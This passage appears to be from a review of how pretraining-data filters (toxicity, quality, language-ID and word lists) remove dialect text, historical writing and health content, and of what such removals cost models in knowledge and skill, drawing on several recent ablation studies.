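These two percentages are weak evidence because the raters hardly agreed. Their kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, which is no better than chance. They agreed much more on whether a text seemed to come from a native speaker, with a kappa of 0.62.

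### Do newer filters do the same?

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters: a language identifier, the toxicity classifier made for Dolma and 14 quality filters, several of which use language models as judges. They took 235,490 texts that the detector rated at least 80% likely to be AAL, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be standard English. All came from RedPajama-v2, a large, lightly filtered collection of web pages.

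Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave texts in African American Language lower average scores, which makes those texts more likely to be removed.

This result shows the direction of the difference but not how much AAL a developer would lose. The researchers compared average scores, but removal depends on how many texts fall below a threshold. They also chose texts with high detector probabilities. In C4, native speakers found the fewest features of AAL in texts with probabilities that high. If many of the RedPajama-v2 texts were also lists of search terms and artists' names, a quality filter would be right to give them low scores, whatever dialect they resembled.

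Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their reference text. This is surprising, since Wikipedia is written in standard English. The subject of the pages may be the reason. *AboutMe* found that a Wikipedia-based classifier set to keep the best-scoring 10% of all pages kept 21% of pages about music and bands. A page about rappers might score well because of its subject, despite its dialect.

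In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues tested the filters on AAL from different sources. Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of spoken conversations than to either tweets or hip-hop lyrics, and 12 gave higher scores to tweets than to lyrics. How much AAL a filter removes therefore depends partly on which kinds the collection contains.

### How much AAL reaches the corpora?

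Deas and colleagues examined 12 corpora in all. The table shows eight of them, with C4 in both versions.

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 with the word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DataComp-LM's filtered corpus | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
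| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the highest share, and FineWeb-Edu has the lowest. However, the RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample and could be as low as 0.09%, which would put it below C4 without the word list. The corpora also differ in their sources and dates, except for the two versions of C4, which differ only in one filter.

In FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, the share of documents in African American Language (AAL) is about one-thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. Most of this drop may have little to do with dialect, since lyrics and forum posts rarely count as educational in any variety of English. Even so, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu would have almost no AAL to learn from.

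Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the filters gave conversation transcripts their highest scores, but few such transcripts are online. Only 5% of the AAL documents in C4 came from sites on a list of about 99,000 popular ones, and most of those were entertainment sites.

The figures for C4 partly support this view. Dropping the word list would raise the share of AAL documents from 0.07% to only 0.11%. But both versions had already gone through C4's other filters, including one that dropped every page a language identifier rated less than 99% likely to be English. The comparison doesn't measure how much AAL that filter removed. The figures for FineWeb-Edu also suggest that a strict quality filter can remove nearly all the AAL in the source text.

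### English from other countries

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, tested their language identifier for dialect bias on the International Corpus of English, a collection of spoken and written English from countries including India, Jamaica and Singapore. Dolma kept pages that scored at least 0.5 for English, and every document in the collection passed. Most would have passed at 0.9. This is weak evidence about C4, which used a different identifier and a minimum score of 0.99.

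Researchers tested their toxicity classifier by comparing comments from Reddit communities devoted to particular countries. At every threshold, the shares flagged in any two places differed by less than five percentage points, which the researchers took as a sign of little or no bias. They called the communities a "crude proxy" for dialect because the test assumed that commenters lived in the country and spoke its variety of English. The test also assumed that about the same share of comments was actually toxic in each place.

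Five percentage points can be a large difference when a filter flags few comments. A classifier that flagged 5% of comments from one country and 9% from another, nearly twice the rate, would pass this test. The test also compared countries, so it could not detect bias against AAL within the United States. When Deas and colleagues tested the same classifier on AAL, it was one of the 13 filters that favored standard English.

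*AboutMe* covers more filters and uses web pages. The researchers located 6.5 million websites using the places named on their "about" pages. Several filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia. When the researchers removed the pages that one language identifier, CLD2, scored lowest, they removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe.

Subject matter was partly responsible, since 29% of the websites from Eastern Asia belonged to a low-scoring group about equipment and product quality. But even after the researchers accounted for topic and length, all four language identifiers gave pages from Asia the lowest scores. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. On others, the software misidentified names of people, products and places as foreign text. Both problems remove English writing by people outside the main English-speaking countries,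 though neither is quite the same as rejecting a dialect.

The researchers did not measure race or dialect, which people seldom state on their websites. The rules written for Gopher removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. The researchers had expected filters to remove individuals' pages more often, since individuals tend to write more informally. Informality alone is therefore unlikely to explain why filters give AAL low scores.

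Quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to the pages of people in less prestigious occupations. *AboutMe* also cites a study of high-school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter favored writing from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

### Other languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available moderation systems, ranging from a keyword list to two recent guardrail models, in eleven languages. Each system had to tell harmful sentences from harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

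More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but little better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The gap between the languages they handled best and worst therefore grew as the systems improved.

The study is about moderating messages, not filtering web pages, but it shows a problem with judging any filter only by its false positives. A system that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing in it, so it wrongly flags few harmless messages and appears fair to that language's speakers. A training filter with the same weakness would keep nearly all the harmless text in that language, but also most of the harmful text.

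## Do they remove historical writing?

Filters built for modern web pages can misclassify old writing as abuse or gibberish. Researchers have shown how this happens, but there is little evidence of how often. Much old writing never reaches a filter, because web crawls mostly miss the library scans that contain it.

### Web crawls hold little old text

A web crawler can find writing from before computers only if someone has scanned or typed it and put it on a page the crawler can read. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to turn one scanned collection into training data. Google began scanning books from Harvard Library in 2006. To get the files back, the researchers had to write their own software and ask Google to convert most of the volumes into a downloadable format, which took at least 15 days. They then published the text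 of 983,004 volumes with no known copyright, about 242 billion tokens. About 60% of the full collection dates from 1820 to 1920.

The Paris company PleIAs built a larger corpus, Common Corpus, from text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. It contains about 2 trillion tokens, of which 886 billion come from books, newspapers and other cultural heritage (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025). In a later version of the paper, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) compared the corpus with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. That figure covers all of Common Corpus, including scientific and government documents, not just old books. Still, it suggests that a model trained only on web pages would lack most of this material even if filters removed nothing by mistake.

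Developers who want a model trained only on text from the past therefore go to libraries and archives. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from the Harvard books. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) did something similar for classical Chinese, using open transcriptions of pre-modern works.

### Scanning errors and old spelling

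Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns a picture of a page into text, makes many mistakes on old type, stained paper and narrow columns. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), a report on a model trained on English from before 1931, shows a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which OCR turned "everything" into "everytliinff" and "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4".

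Some quality filters remove such text because of its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. If the passage has N tokens and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *p*ᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln *p*ᵢ over all N tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Suppose a model assigns every token in a clean 100-token passage a probability of 1 in 20. If scanning errors turn ten of those tokens into strings the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity rises from 20 to about 47, although the other 90 tokens are still readable.

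Old spelling and phrasing probably raise perplexity too, at least when the model doing the scoring was trained on Wikipedia. An experiment by Luo and colleagues gives some indirect support, though it measured correct answers rather than perplexity. They started with a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday activity, and used another model to rewrite the questions in an older setting and style. Two models trained on modern text did worse on the rewritten questions: GPT-2 XL fell from 48% to 41% and Qwen3-4B from 66% to 54%. TypewriterLM rose from 36% to 40%. The questions had no scanning errors, so these changes seem to be due to the style and setting alone.

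Layout rules could do even more damage. Scanned text usually keeps the line breaks of the printed page, so most lines of a book stop in the middle of a sentence. C4 drops every line without end punctuation, which would delete most of the book. FineWeb's limit on short lines could remove newspapers printed in narrow columns. These are inferences from the rules, but the Harvard project shows how much layout affects measurements of text. Before the researchers rejoined the broken lines, 3,001 mainly English volumes had an average sentence length of at least 500 characters. Afterward only 480 did, even though the processing removed less than 1% of the characters in the books overall.

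Developers have a good reason to avoid badly scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary OCR text achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%, so a filter that deletes such text removes much that a developer could have repaired. More ambitious repairs can also change the text. The newer AI transcription systems that Levine and colleagues tried inserted modern facts into the old texts. PleIAs's correction model is generally faithful to the original, but it may rewrite a badly damaged passage instead of restoring it.

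The Harvard team removed very little. It left out volumes with almost no text (fewer than 100 tokens) and gave most of the others two scan-quality scores, which average about 88 out of 100. It listed about 41,000 likely duplicates without deleting them, and published the original text alongside the cleaned version. Developers can set their own thresholds, but they would need to do so carefully. One of the two scores relies on a language identifier that supports only 80 languages. The collection has more than 250, so a clean scan in an unsupported language could score badly. A separate measure of how efficiently a model's vocabulary can encode the text gave very low scores to English volumes that were mainly tables, graphs and sheet music. Their scanned text was nearly useless as it stood, but better software might recover it.

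### What a modern toxicity classifier makes of old text

Before filtering Common Corpus, PleIAs tried a publicly available toxicity classifier that had been trained on modern web text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, report that many of the passages with the highest scores were not toxic by their own standards:

- A Bible passage about permitted foods and tithes scored 0.99 out of 1, possibly because of its archaic language.
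- A newspaper report of a drunken man's attack on his mother also scored 0.99. The researchers wanted to keep such texts, since describing violence is different from promoting it.
- A French text quoting the inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97. It was full of capital letters and garbled accents, both of which are common in scanned text.

The classifier also seemed to react to single words such as "fear" and "army". In one passage, "army" appeared only in a remark that the census would employ more people than the standing army. Word lists have the same weakness. In one collection of historical newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal, but C4's one-word rule would have removed every page that used it.

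These examples come from the top of the range, so they show the kinds of mistakes the classifier makes but not how many it makes. Arnett and colleagues do not report what share of old text the classifier would remove at a given threshold. Anyone could measure this, because the Harvard books and several web filters are public.

Some systems can handle old language. Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues found in *Prompting Across Time* that language models following written instructions were better at classifying insults in Early Modern English than hate speech in a modern test. They attribute this to clearer labels in the historical collection, so it doesn't mean that old insults are easier to recognize. But it suggests that a capable model can handle old vocabulary given a good definition of what to look for.

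### A classifier made for old text

PleIAs then built its own classifier, Celadon, which scores a passage from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: violence, and discrimination by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion, and by disability. A passage that mentions a stereotype or a violent act objectively gets 0, and one that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence gets 3. The people who scored the first examples disregarded slurs so that the classifier would respond to a passage's argument rather than to particular words.

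Those people scored only 15 passages. The researchers compared three language models' scores with theirs and chose Llama 3.1, which came closest. Llama then scored 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, and the researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them.

Celadon gave the same score as Llama on between 80% (for violence) and 98.5% (for disability) of the passages held back for testing. Because 97.9% of the training passages scored 0 for disability, a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well in that category. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, Celadon scored between 70% and 75% in every category. But Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence, so Celadon may share one of the faults it was built to avoid.

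Arnett and colleagues allowed for this by setting lenient thresholds. They added up the five scores and treated passages as follows:

| Total score (out of 15) | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0–3, with no category scoring 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 3 in a single category, or a total of 4–6 | Keep, with a content warning written by Llama |
| 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite the passage to remove the toxicity |

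They chose not to delete passages because digitized public-domain text is scarce. Llama could also classify a flagged passage as harmless and return it unchanged. Langlais and colleagues describe Celadon as part of the pipeline for Common Corpus, which contains many texts that do not meet modern ethical standards.

Llama's scores also give a rough idea of how much old text is hateful. In each of the four categories other than violence, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. No more than about 3% got the top score in any category. An accurate filter aimed only at the worst material would therefore remove a small share of these collections, and a filter that removes much more is probably flagging text for some other reason.

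### Should a model learn from hateful old texts?

One passage that people scored for PleIAs comes from a late 19th-century US newspaper. It reports on a Black politician contesting a seat in Congress, and on the Army's only Black officer, who had just been posted to Haiti, where Frederick Douglass was the American minister. It also uses a racial slur and mocks them. The annotators gave it a 3 for racial bias. The facts and the contempt are in the same few sentences, so a filter can't remove the contempt and keep the facts. If the passage had no high scores in other categories, the PleIAs rules would keep it with a warning.

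A developer may reasonably not want a chatbot to repeat such language. Levine and colleagues warn that their historical models can produce offensive text, as do Luo and colleagues, who plan to add guardrails to future releases. The Harvard collection comes with a similar warning about racism, sexism, colonial attitudes and inaccurate information. Inaccuracy matters most in medicine, where a model that repeated a 19th-century treatment as advice could hurt someone.

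A model trained without old texts can draw only on what later writers chose to record about slavery, colonial rule and past medicine. It may lose few of the best-known facts, because modern accounts of famous events are plentiful. When Luo and colleagues asked a small modern Google model about 2,148 events from Wikipedia's timelines, it dated and explained 1,744 (81%) correctly, though its training data may also have included old books. Old sources matter more for things that later summaries tend to leave out, such as how slaveholders defended slavery or what a doctor in 1850 believed about fever. They also preserve older meanings of words. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on texts from particular periods were useful for studying how meanings changed.

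For these purposes, rewriting a text can be worse than deleting it. Arnett and colleagues told Llama to keep the original style and tone as far as possible when rewriting. A racist editorial could therefore become a tolerant one in convincing 19th-century prose, and a model trained on many such rewrites would learn a false picture of the past. Luo and colleagues worry about modern values getting into their historical corpus by accident, because this is hard to detect. The Harvard team kept its texts in their original form to preserve their context. Adding a content warning also leaves the original text intact.

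Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue that choices like these are value judgments even when developers treat them as technical. They describe pretraining corpora as informal archives, because both gather a society's writing and affect what people can later learn from it. Archivists call deciding what is worth keeping "appraisal", and they have long debated whose records it leaves out. Toxicity filtering is also a form of appraisal, but its standards are usually implicit. Removing text because of a word list is, in their view, "at least partly a decision about who or what matters". Including hateful text in a widely used corpus can also lend it authority and spread it further, so they don't conclude that developers should keep everything. Archivists who look after hateful colonial records consult experts and members of the groups described,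 then mark or annotate the offensive passages.

The comparison with archives has limits. A document that an archive rejects may be destroyed, while a Harvard book left out of a corpus is still in the library. Annotation may also work less well on a model than on a historian, who can keep a warning separate from the colonial report it accompanies. But Desai and colleagues' minimum demand, that developers document what they exclude, how and why, doesn't depend on the comparison. For old text, that would at least let a historian find out whether a model's training data left out the newspapers of 1890 or included only a cleaned-up version.

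## What does the removed text cost a model in knowledge and skill?

Filtering C4 by toxicity score has lowered models' question-answering performance by up to about 3%. Removing nearly all medical text reduced models' scores on medical exams to roughly the level of random guessing, while their scores in most other subjects barely changed. Accidentally losing some writing on sexual health probably has an effect between these two in size, but none of the experiments below tested it directly.

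### How an ablation isolates a filter's effect

Researchers measure a filter's effect with an ablation, in which they train two models the same way, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and give both the same tests. If the scores differ consistently, the filter is responsible. Comparing two existing models shows little about a filter, because the models also differ in size, sources and training.

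A filter changes the mix of text and also shrinks it, so a model trained on the filtered corpus may do worse because it needed the missing pages in particular or because it had less to learn from. Training a third model on a corpus that has lost the same amount of text at random would separate these two explanations. Two runs on the same corpus also give slightly different models. Pretraining is so expensive that researchers often train each model only once, so a difference of a percent or so may be due to chance.

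An average score can also hide a large loss. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects, including human sexuality. If a filter cut a model's score on that subject from 70% to 40% and changed nothing else, the average across subjects would fall by about half a percentage point (30 ÷ 57), which a developer could easily attribute to chance.

### Toxicity and quality filters in 2023

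For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns), which is small by current standards. They started from two corpora, the Pile and a version of C4 without its word-list filter, and changed one thing at a time. Before testing a model on a task, they trained it further on examples of that task.

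The toxicity filter removed every document that Google's Perspective service scored above a threshold. The table compares models trained on the filtered versions of C4 with one trained on all of it. "All questions" is the average over seven groups of questions, such as those based on Wikipedia, books or biomedical text.

| Threshold | Share of C4 kept | All questions | Biomedical questions | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity |
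|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | −0.5% | 0% | −0.7% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −3.0% | −9% | −0.9% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −2.9% | −24% | −1.6% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −3.3% | −35% | −1.8% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −2.5% | −52% | −5.2% |

The filter reduced toxic output, although the same tool, Perspective, was used both to select the text to remove and to score what the models wrote. Filtering also caused a modest loss of knowledge and weakened the models' ability to recognize abuse. On the hardest of four recognition tests, the strictest filter cut the score from 84.2 to 75.6. A model trained on little abusive text apparently has trouble identifying abuse, even after further training on labeled examples.

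Scores on biomedical questions fell by 3% when the filter removed only 5% of the text. This could mean that the filter removes medical pages disproportionately, but the loss did not grow as the filter became stricter, so some of it may be chance. The biomedical questions also include school science, and they don't measure knowledge of sexual health separately.

Longpre and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores. Compared with the unfiltered model, the resulting model was 1.4% better at recognizing toxicity and 1.7% better at answering questions, but its toxic output was 16% higher.

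C4's word list removed more text than the Perspective filter for nearly the same reduction in toxic output. The list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output by 26%, while Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% and reduced it by 24%. The comparison of question answering by subject covers only the Perspective filter, so it doesn't show how the word list affected a model's knowledge.

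Quality filtering, unlike toxicity filtering, improved question answering. The researchers used the classifier from two earlier Google models, PaLM and GLaM, which gives higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the 9% of C4 with the worst scores raised question answering by 2.5% overall and by 6.1% on biomedical questions. Even a model trained on less than half of C4 did slightly better than one trained on all of it, so the amount of text removed may not fully explain why the toxicity filter made models worse.

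But the quality filter also lowered scores on questions about books by 2% to 7% and raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. It is hard to predict which subjects such a filter will help. Biomedical papers got low quality scores, yet scores on biomedical questions were among those that improved most when the web pages were filtered.

Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. For example, the paper reports two scores for the unfiltered C4 model on one recognition test, 91.2 in one set of results and 93.1 in another. The steady decline in the "all questions" column is therefore better evidence than any single figure in it.

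### When one source or period is missing

In another set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. A model trained without PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, did 5.8% worse on biomedical questions but only 1.2% worse on average, so the average understated the biomedical loss. The example is imperfect because the same model also did 5.9% worse on common-sense questions, which have little to do with medical papers.

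Removing a specialist source did not always lower scores on its own subject. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2% without academic papers but fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl. The researchers suggest that broad collections of web pages and books cover enough topics to make up for a missing specialist source. Deleting a clinic's page may therefore do a model little harm if Wikipedia and a textbook contain the same facts. The result also makes mistakes in filtering the web more worrying, because models learned much of what they knew about other subjects from the web.

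The researchers also tested how the age of the training text affects performance, which is relevant to historical writing. They trained four models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from known years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test material lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. Further training on examples from the same year as the test material did not remove the gap. Newer models did worse on older material, though the drop was steeper for older models tested on newer material. The experiment spans only about a decade, so it can't measure how much a model loses when its training data contains no newspapers from 1890.

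### Do large models need filters at all?

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* whether a model with enough computing power would do better if its training data were not filtered. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it removes | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier doesn't rate as English | 28.2% |
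| Repetition | Pages with many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two very common words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus what similar rules catch | 13% |
| DataComp-LM | The same, plus duplicates and pages with low quality scores | 2.1% |

They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text for as long as that helped or their computing budget allowed. They then measured how well each model predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written educational texts. All three are fairly clean English, so the test should have favored the filters.

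Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, and it seemed that more training would not change that. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. They even predicted English better after training on all of the text than after training on only the part the classifier accepted as English, which was less than a third of it.

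The DataComp-LM version contained only about 14 million tokens, so it may have done worse because it was too small. The researchers checked this by giving that filter about 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words in random order. Either kind made small models worse. A model with 330 million parameters did almost as well with the random strings as without them, and after enough training it benefited from the shuffled pages, even when they outnumbered the real ones several times over. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", and a large model can learn from the two words occurring together.

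The paper explains the role of size with a simplified model of learning. Suppose the training text contains several unrelated patterns, some useful and some junk, and a model has room for only *r* of them. Its lowest possible error is then:

lowest error = unavoidable noise + the sum of σⱼ² over every pattern the model has no room for

Here σⱼ is the strength of pattern *j*. A small model has room for only the strongest patterns. If some of these are junk, it has to leave out useful ones. A model with room for every pattern loses nothing by learning junk. The proof assumes that patterns never overlap, but in real text they do, so it illustrates the experimental results without proving that they hold in general.

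If large models can learn even from shuffled pages, they can almost certainly learn something from an ordinary health page that a quality filter rejects for its layout or style. But the study does not show that developers should stop filtering now. Larger samples needed more passes through the text, and therefore much more computation, before the unfiltered version overtook RefinedWeb's. Mohri and colleagues estimate that reaching that point with a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest recent training runs. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030. Their estimate also extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. They still expect filtering to help when less computing power than that is available.

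They did not test a toxicity filter or word list on its own either. They measured how well a model predicts text, which does not show whether it would insult its users. They studied only pretraining, and later training stages may be more sensitive to bad text.

### When the remaining text is less accurate

False statements are a different problem from junk, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that it is. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects, including medical genetics, and had a language model judge whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one.

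They also worked out when a filter makes a model more accurate, on the assumption that the model answers a question by taking a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let *p* be the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, *b* the share of that correct text the filter keeps, and *a* the share of the incorrect text it keeps. After filtering, the probability of a right answer is:

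*p*′ = *pb* ÷ (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

The filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the correct text than of the incorrect text (*b* greater than *a*). Suppose 90% of the text on a question about contraception is correct. A filter that removes half of the incorrect text and a tenth of the correct text raises the probability of a correct answer to 94%. One that removes half of the correct text and a tenth of the incorrect text lowers it to 83%.

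A word list could have the second effect on text about sexual health. Clinics use the names of body parts and sexual acts, which are on the list, while someone passing on a myth may use euphemisms. The numbers here are invented, so whether this happens in practice is an open question. The formula also depends only on the balance between right and wrong text. A filter that removed 99% of both would leave *p*′ unchanged, though a real model trained on the remainder would probably know much less.

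### What happens when a model loses a whole subject

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medical text from a training corpus. They wanted to test whether filtering could keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon, and chose medicine as a harmless substitute that small models can learn. Their results also show how a model behaves when it is trained on almost no medical text.

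Most filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed single tokens, in these steps:

1. They ran about 128,000 academic papers, books and web pages through Gemma 2, a Google model, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, such as drug research. Another language model described the features, and a third picked out the medical ones. About 600 remained after a check on the descriptions.
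2. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", this marks the whole phrase instead of just the last word.
3. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens. It considers the words on both sides of a token, so it can tell a virus that infects people from one that infects computers.
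4. They ran this classifier on FineWeb-Edu and treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. In the milder version, the model still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaced each one.
5. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the results, and compared them with models trained on the full corpus and on a corpus without its medical documents.

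"Medical" covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology and disease, but not pregnancy, public health or psychiatry. Passing mentions of body parts did not count either.

The largest models trained on filtered text scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. With the stricter token filter, the largest model predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, an unfiltered model would have needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. Filtering affected larger models more than smaller ones, so tests on a small model may underestimate what a large one would lose.

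Rathi and Radford also had the models answer common health questions in their own words, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers tenfold according to one passage in the paper, and up to twentyfold according to another. Some answers were obvious nonsense, such as the statement that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Others read well but were wrong. One model told a user that their dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

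The models therefore still gave fluent answers about the missing subject without indicating that they lacked information on it, so a user would not have been warned when an answer was wrong.

Token filtering slightly lowered exam scores in biology, the subject closest to the filtered one, and had no noticeable effect on scores in other subjects, scientific or not, so an average over many subjects would have hidden most of the damage.

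### The cost of removing whole documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, and medical words are scattered across many pages. About 23% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu had no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Rathi and Radford did not want to remove the other half.

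The researchers compared the two methods by filtering between 3% and 50% of the corpus with each and training 521-million-parameter models on what was left. For the same loss of medical ability, the token-filtered models predicted biology papers better. Models trained with either method scored about equally well on exams in the subjects the researchers wanted to keep, so the advantage of token filtering is clearer for predicting text than for answering questions.

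In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a document filter as a baseline for testing another method. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by how medical they seemed and removed the top 20% of the text. On their test documents, the filter caught 99% of the medical ones, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. They accepted these mistakes because they wanted very few medical documents to get through.

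The researchers then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers to test questions. They reported the results as a loss, where an increase of *x* means that the typical probability of each token in the answer is multiplied by e⁻ˣ. For models with about a billion parameters, the filter had these effects:

| Questions | Increase in loss | Probability compared with the unfiltered model |
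|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.27 | 28% |
| Biology | 0.44 | 64% |
| Other subjects | 0.03 | 97% |

Three smaller models showed the same pattern. The loss in biology was about a third of the loss in medicine, although the filter was not meant to remove biology text. Glarou and Jaggi note that false positives remove text a model could have used. But some of the loss in biology probably comes from removing the medical documents, which also explain cells and genes. The study did not vary the filter's accuracy, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

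Further training did not easily repair the damage. After training on about 120,000 tokens of PubMed papers, roughly the length of a novel, a filtered model with 521 million parameters predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, but it came no closer to that model on medical questions. It had apparently learned how medical papers are written but not much of the medicine. More training might restore more of that knowledge.

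### Minority dialects and writing about minorities

Removing a dialect from the training data reduces a model's skill more than its store of facts. A model trained on little African American Language (AAL) may misread a question or continue a conversation badly, even if it has learned the relevant facts.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that several techniques for making models less toxic also made them less useful on African American Language (AAL) and on text that mentioned minorities. They gave the models openings in different dialects or with mentions of different groups, then used automatic measures and human raters to judge the quality of the text that followed.

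They traced the problem to the examples of toxic text that these techniques learn from. If people have labeled many posts in AAL or about minorities as toxic, a program can learn to treat the dialect or a group's name as a sign of toxicity. It then steers the model away from both. Sap and colleagues had found the same fault in classifiers trained on tweets.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) likewise found that a toxicity classifier's bias carries over to the language model. They also found that automatic toxicity scores differ from people's judgments, so a model's scores can improve a lot without the model seeming much safer to the people who use it.

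Both studies cover techniques that act on a model after it has been trained, as well as filtering of pretraining text. According to Longpre and colleagues, Welbl's team found that using a toxicity classifier reduced toxic output more than filtering the training data did, but Xu's team found that the classifier approach was the worst for predicting text from underrepresented communities. Data filtering may therefore harm dialects less than some of the alternatives do. Both teams used models that are now more than five years old.

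Later experiments have measured related effects. The *Pretrainer's Guide* showed that toxicity filtering makes a model worse at recognizing hate speech, which matters to the groups targeted by such speech, but it did not test how well the models understood any dialect. Deas and colleagues counted how much AAL remains in recent corpora, which shows how much AAL is available for a model to learn from but not how well the model learns it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that larger models did better without an English filter. Such filters tend to give low scores to AAL and English from Asia, but the test text was ordinary web English, so the benefit for speakers of other varieties could be larger or smaller.

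### Losing part of a subject by accident

The medical experiments removed almost all the text on their subject, but a filter that removes a subject by accident usually leaves a good deal of it, and models can learn a lot from that. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed a small share of their classifier's labels, which let some medical text back in, filtering became much less effective. It also became about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training. Glarou and Jaggi cite similar evidence that even a few documents on a subject can undo much of a filter's effect.

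A model trained without 30% of the benign pages on sexual health, as in the invented corpus earlier, would therefore probably still know the common facts, because many other pages, books and encyclopedias repeat them. This is also the most likely reason toxicity filters only slightly reduced the performance of Longpre's models on general questions.

The overall share can mislead, though, because accidental filters do not remove pages at random. C4's one-word rule might spare a page about herpes, but it would almost certainly remove a guide to preventing infection during anal sex, along with nearly every other page that discusses the topic plainly. For that topic, the medical experiments may show the damage better than the ablations of toxicity filters do. The people most likely to ask about it are often gay men, whose pages the word list also removed more often than average for other reasons.

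Losing text also matters more when the material is rare. If a thousand pages explain how a condom works, removing a third of them changes little, but if only three pages describe how a particular drug interacts with hormone treatment for transgender patients, removing them could eliminate the fact altogether. The same applies to dialects such as AAL, which is already so rare in pretraining corpora that losing even part of it could leave a model with too little to learn from.

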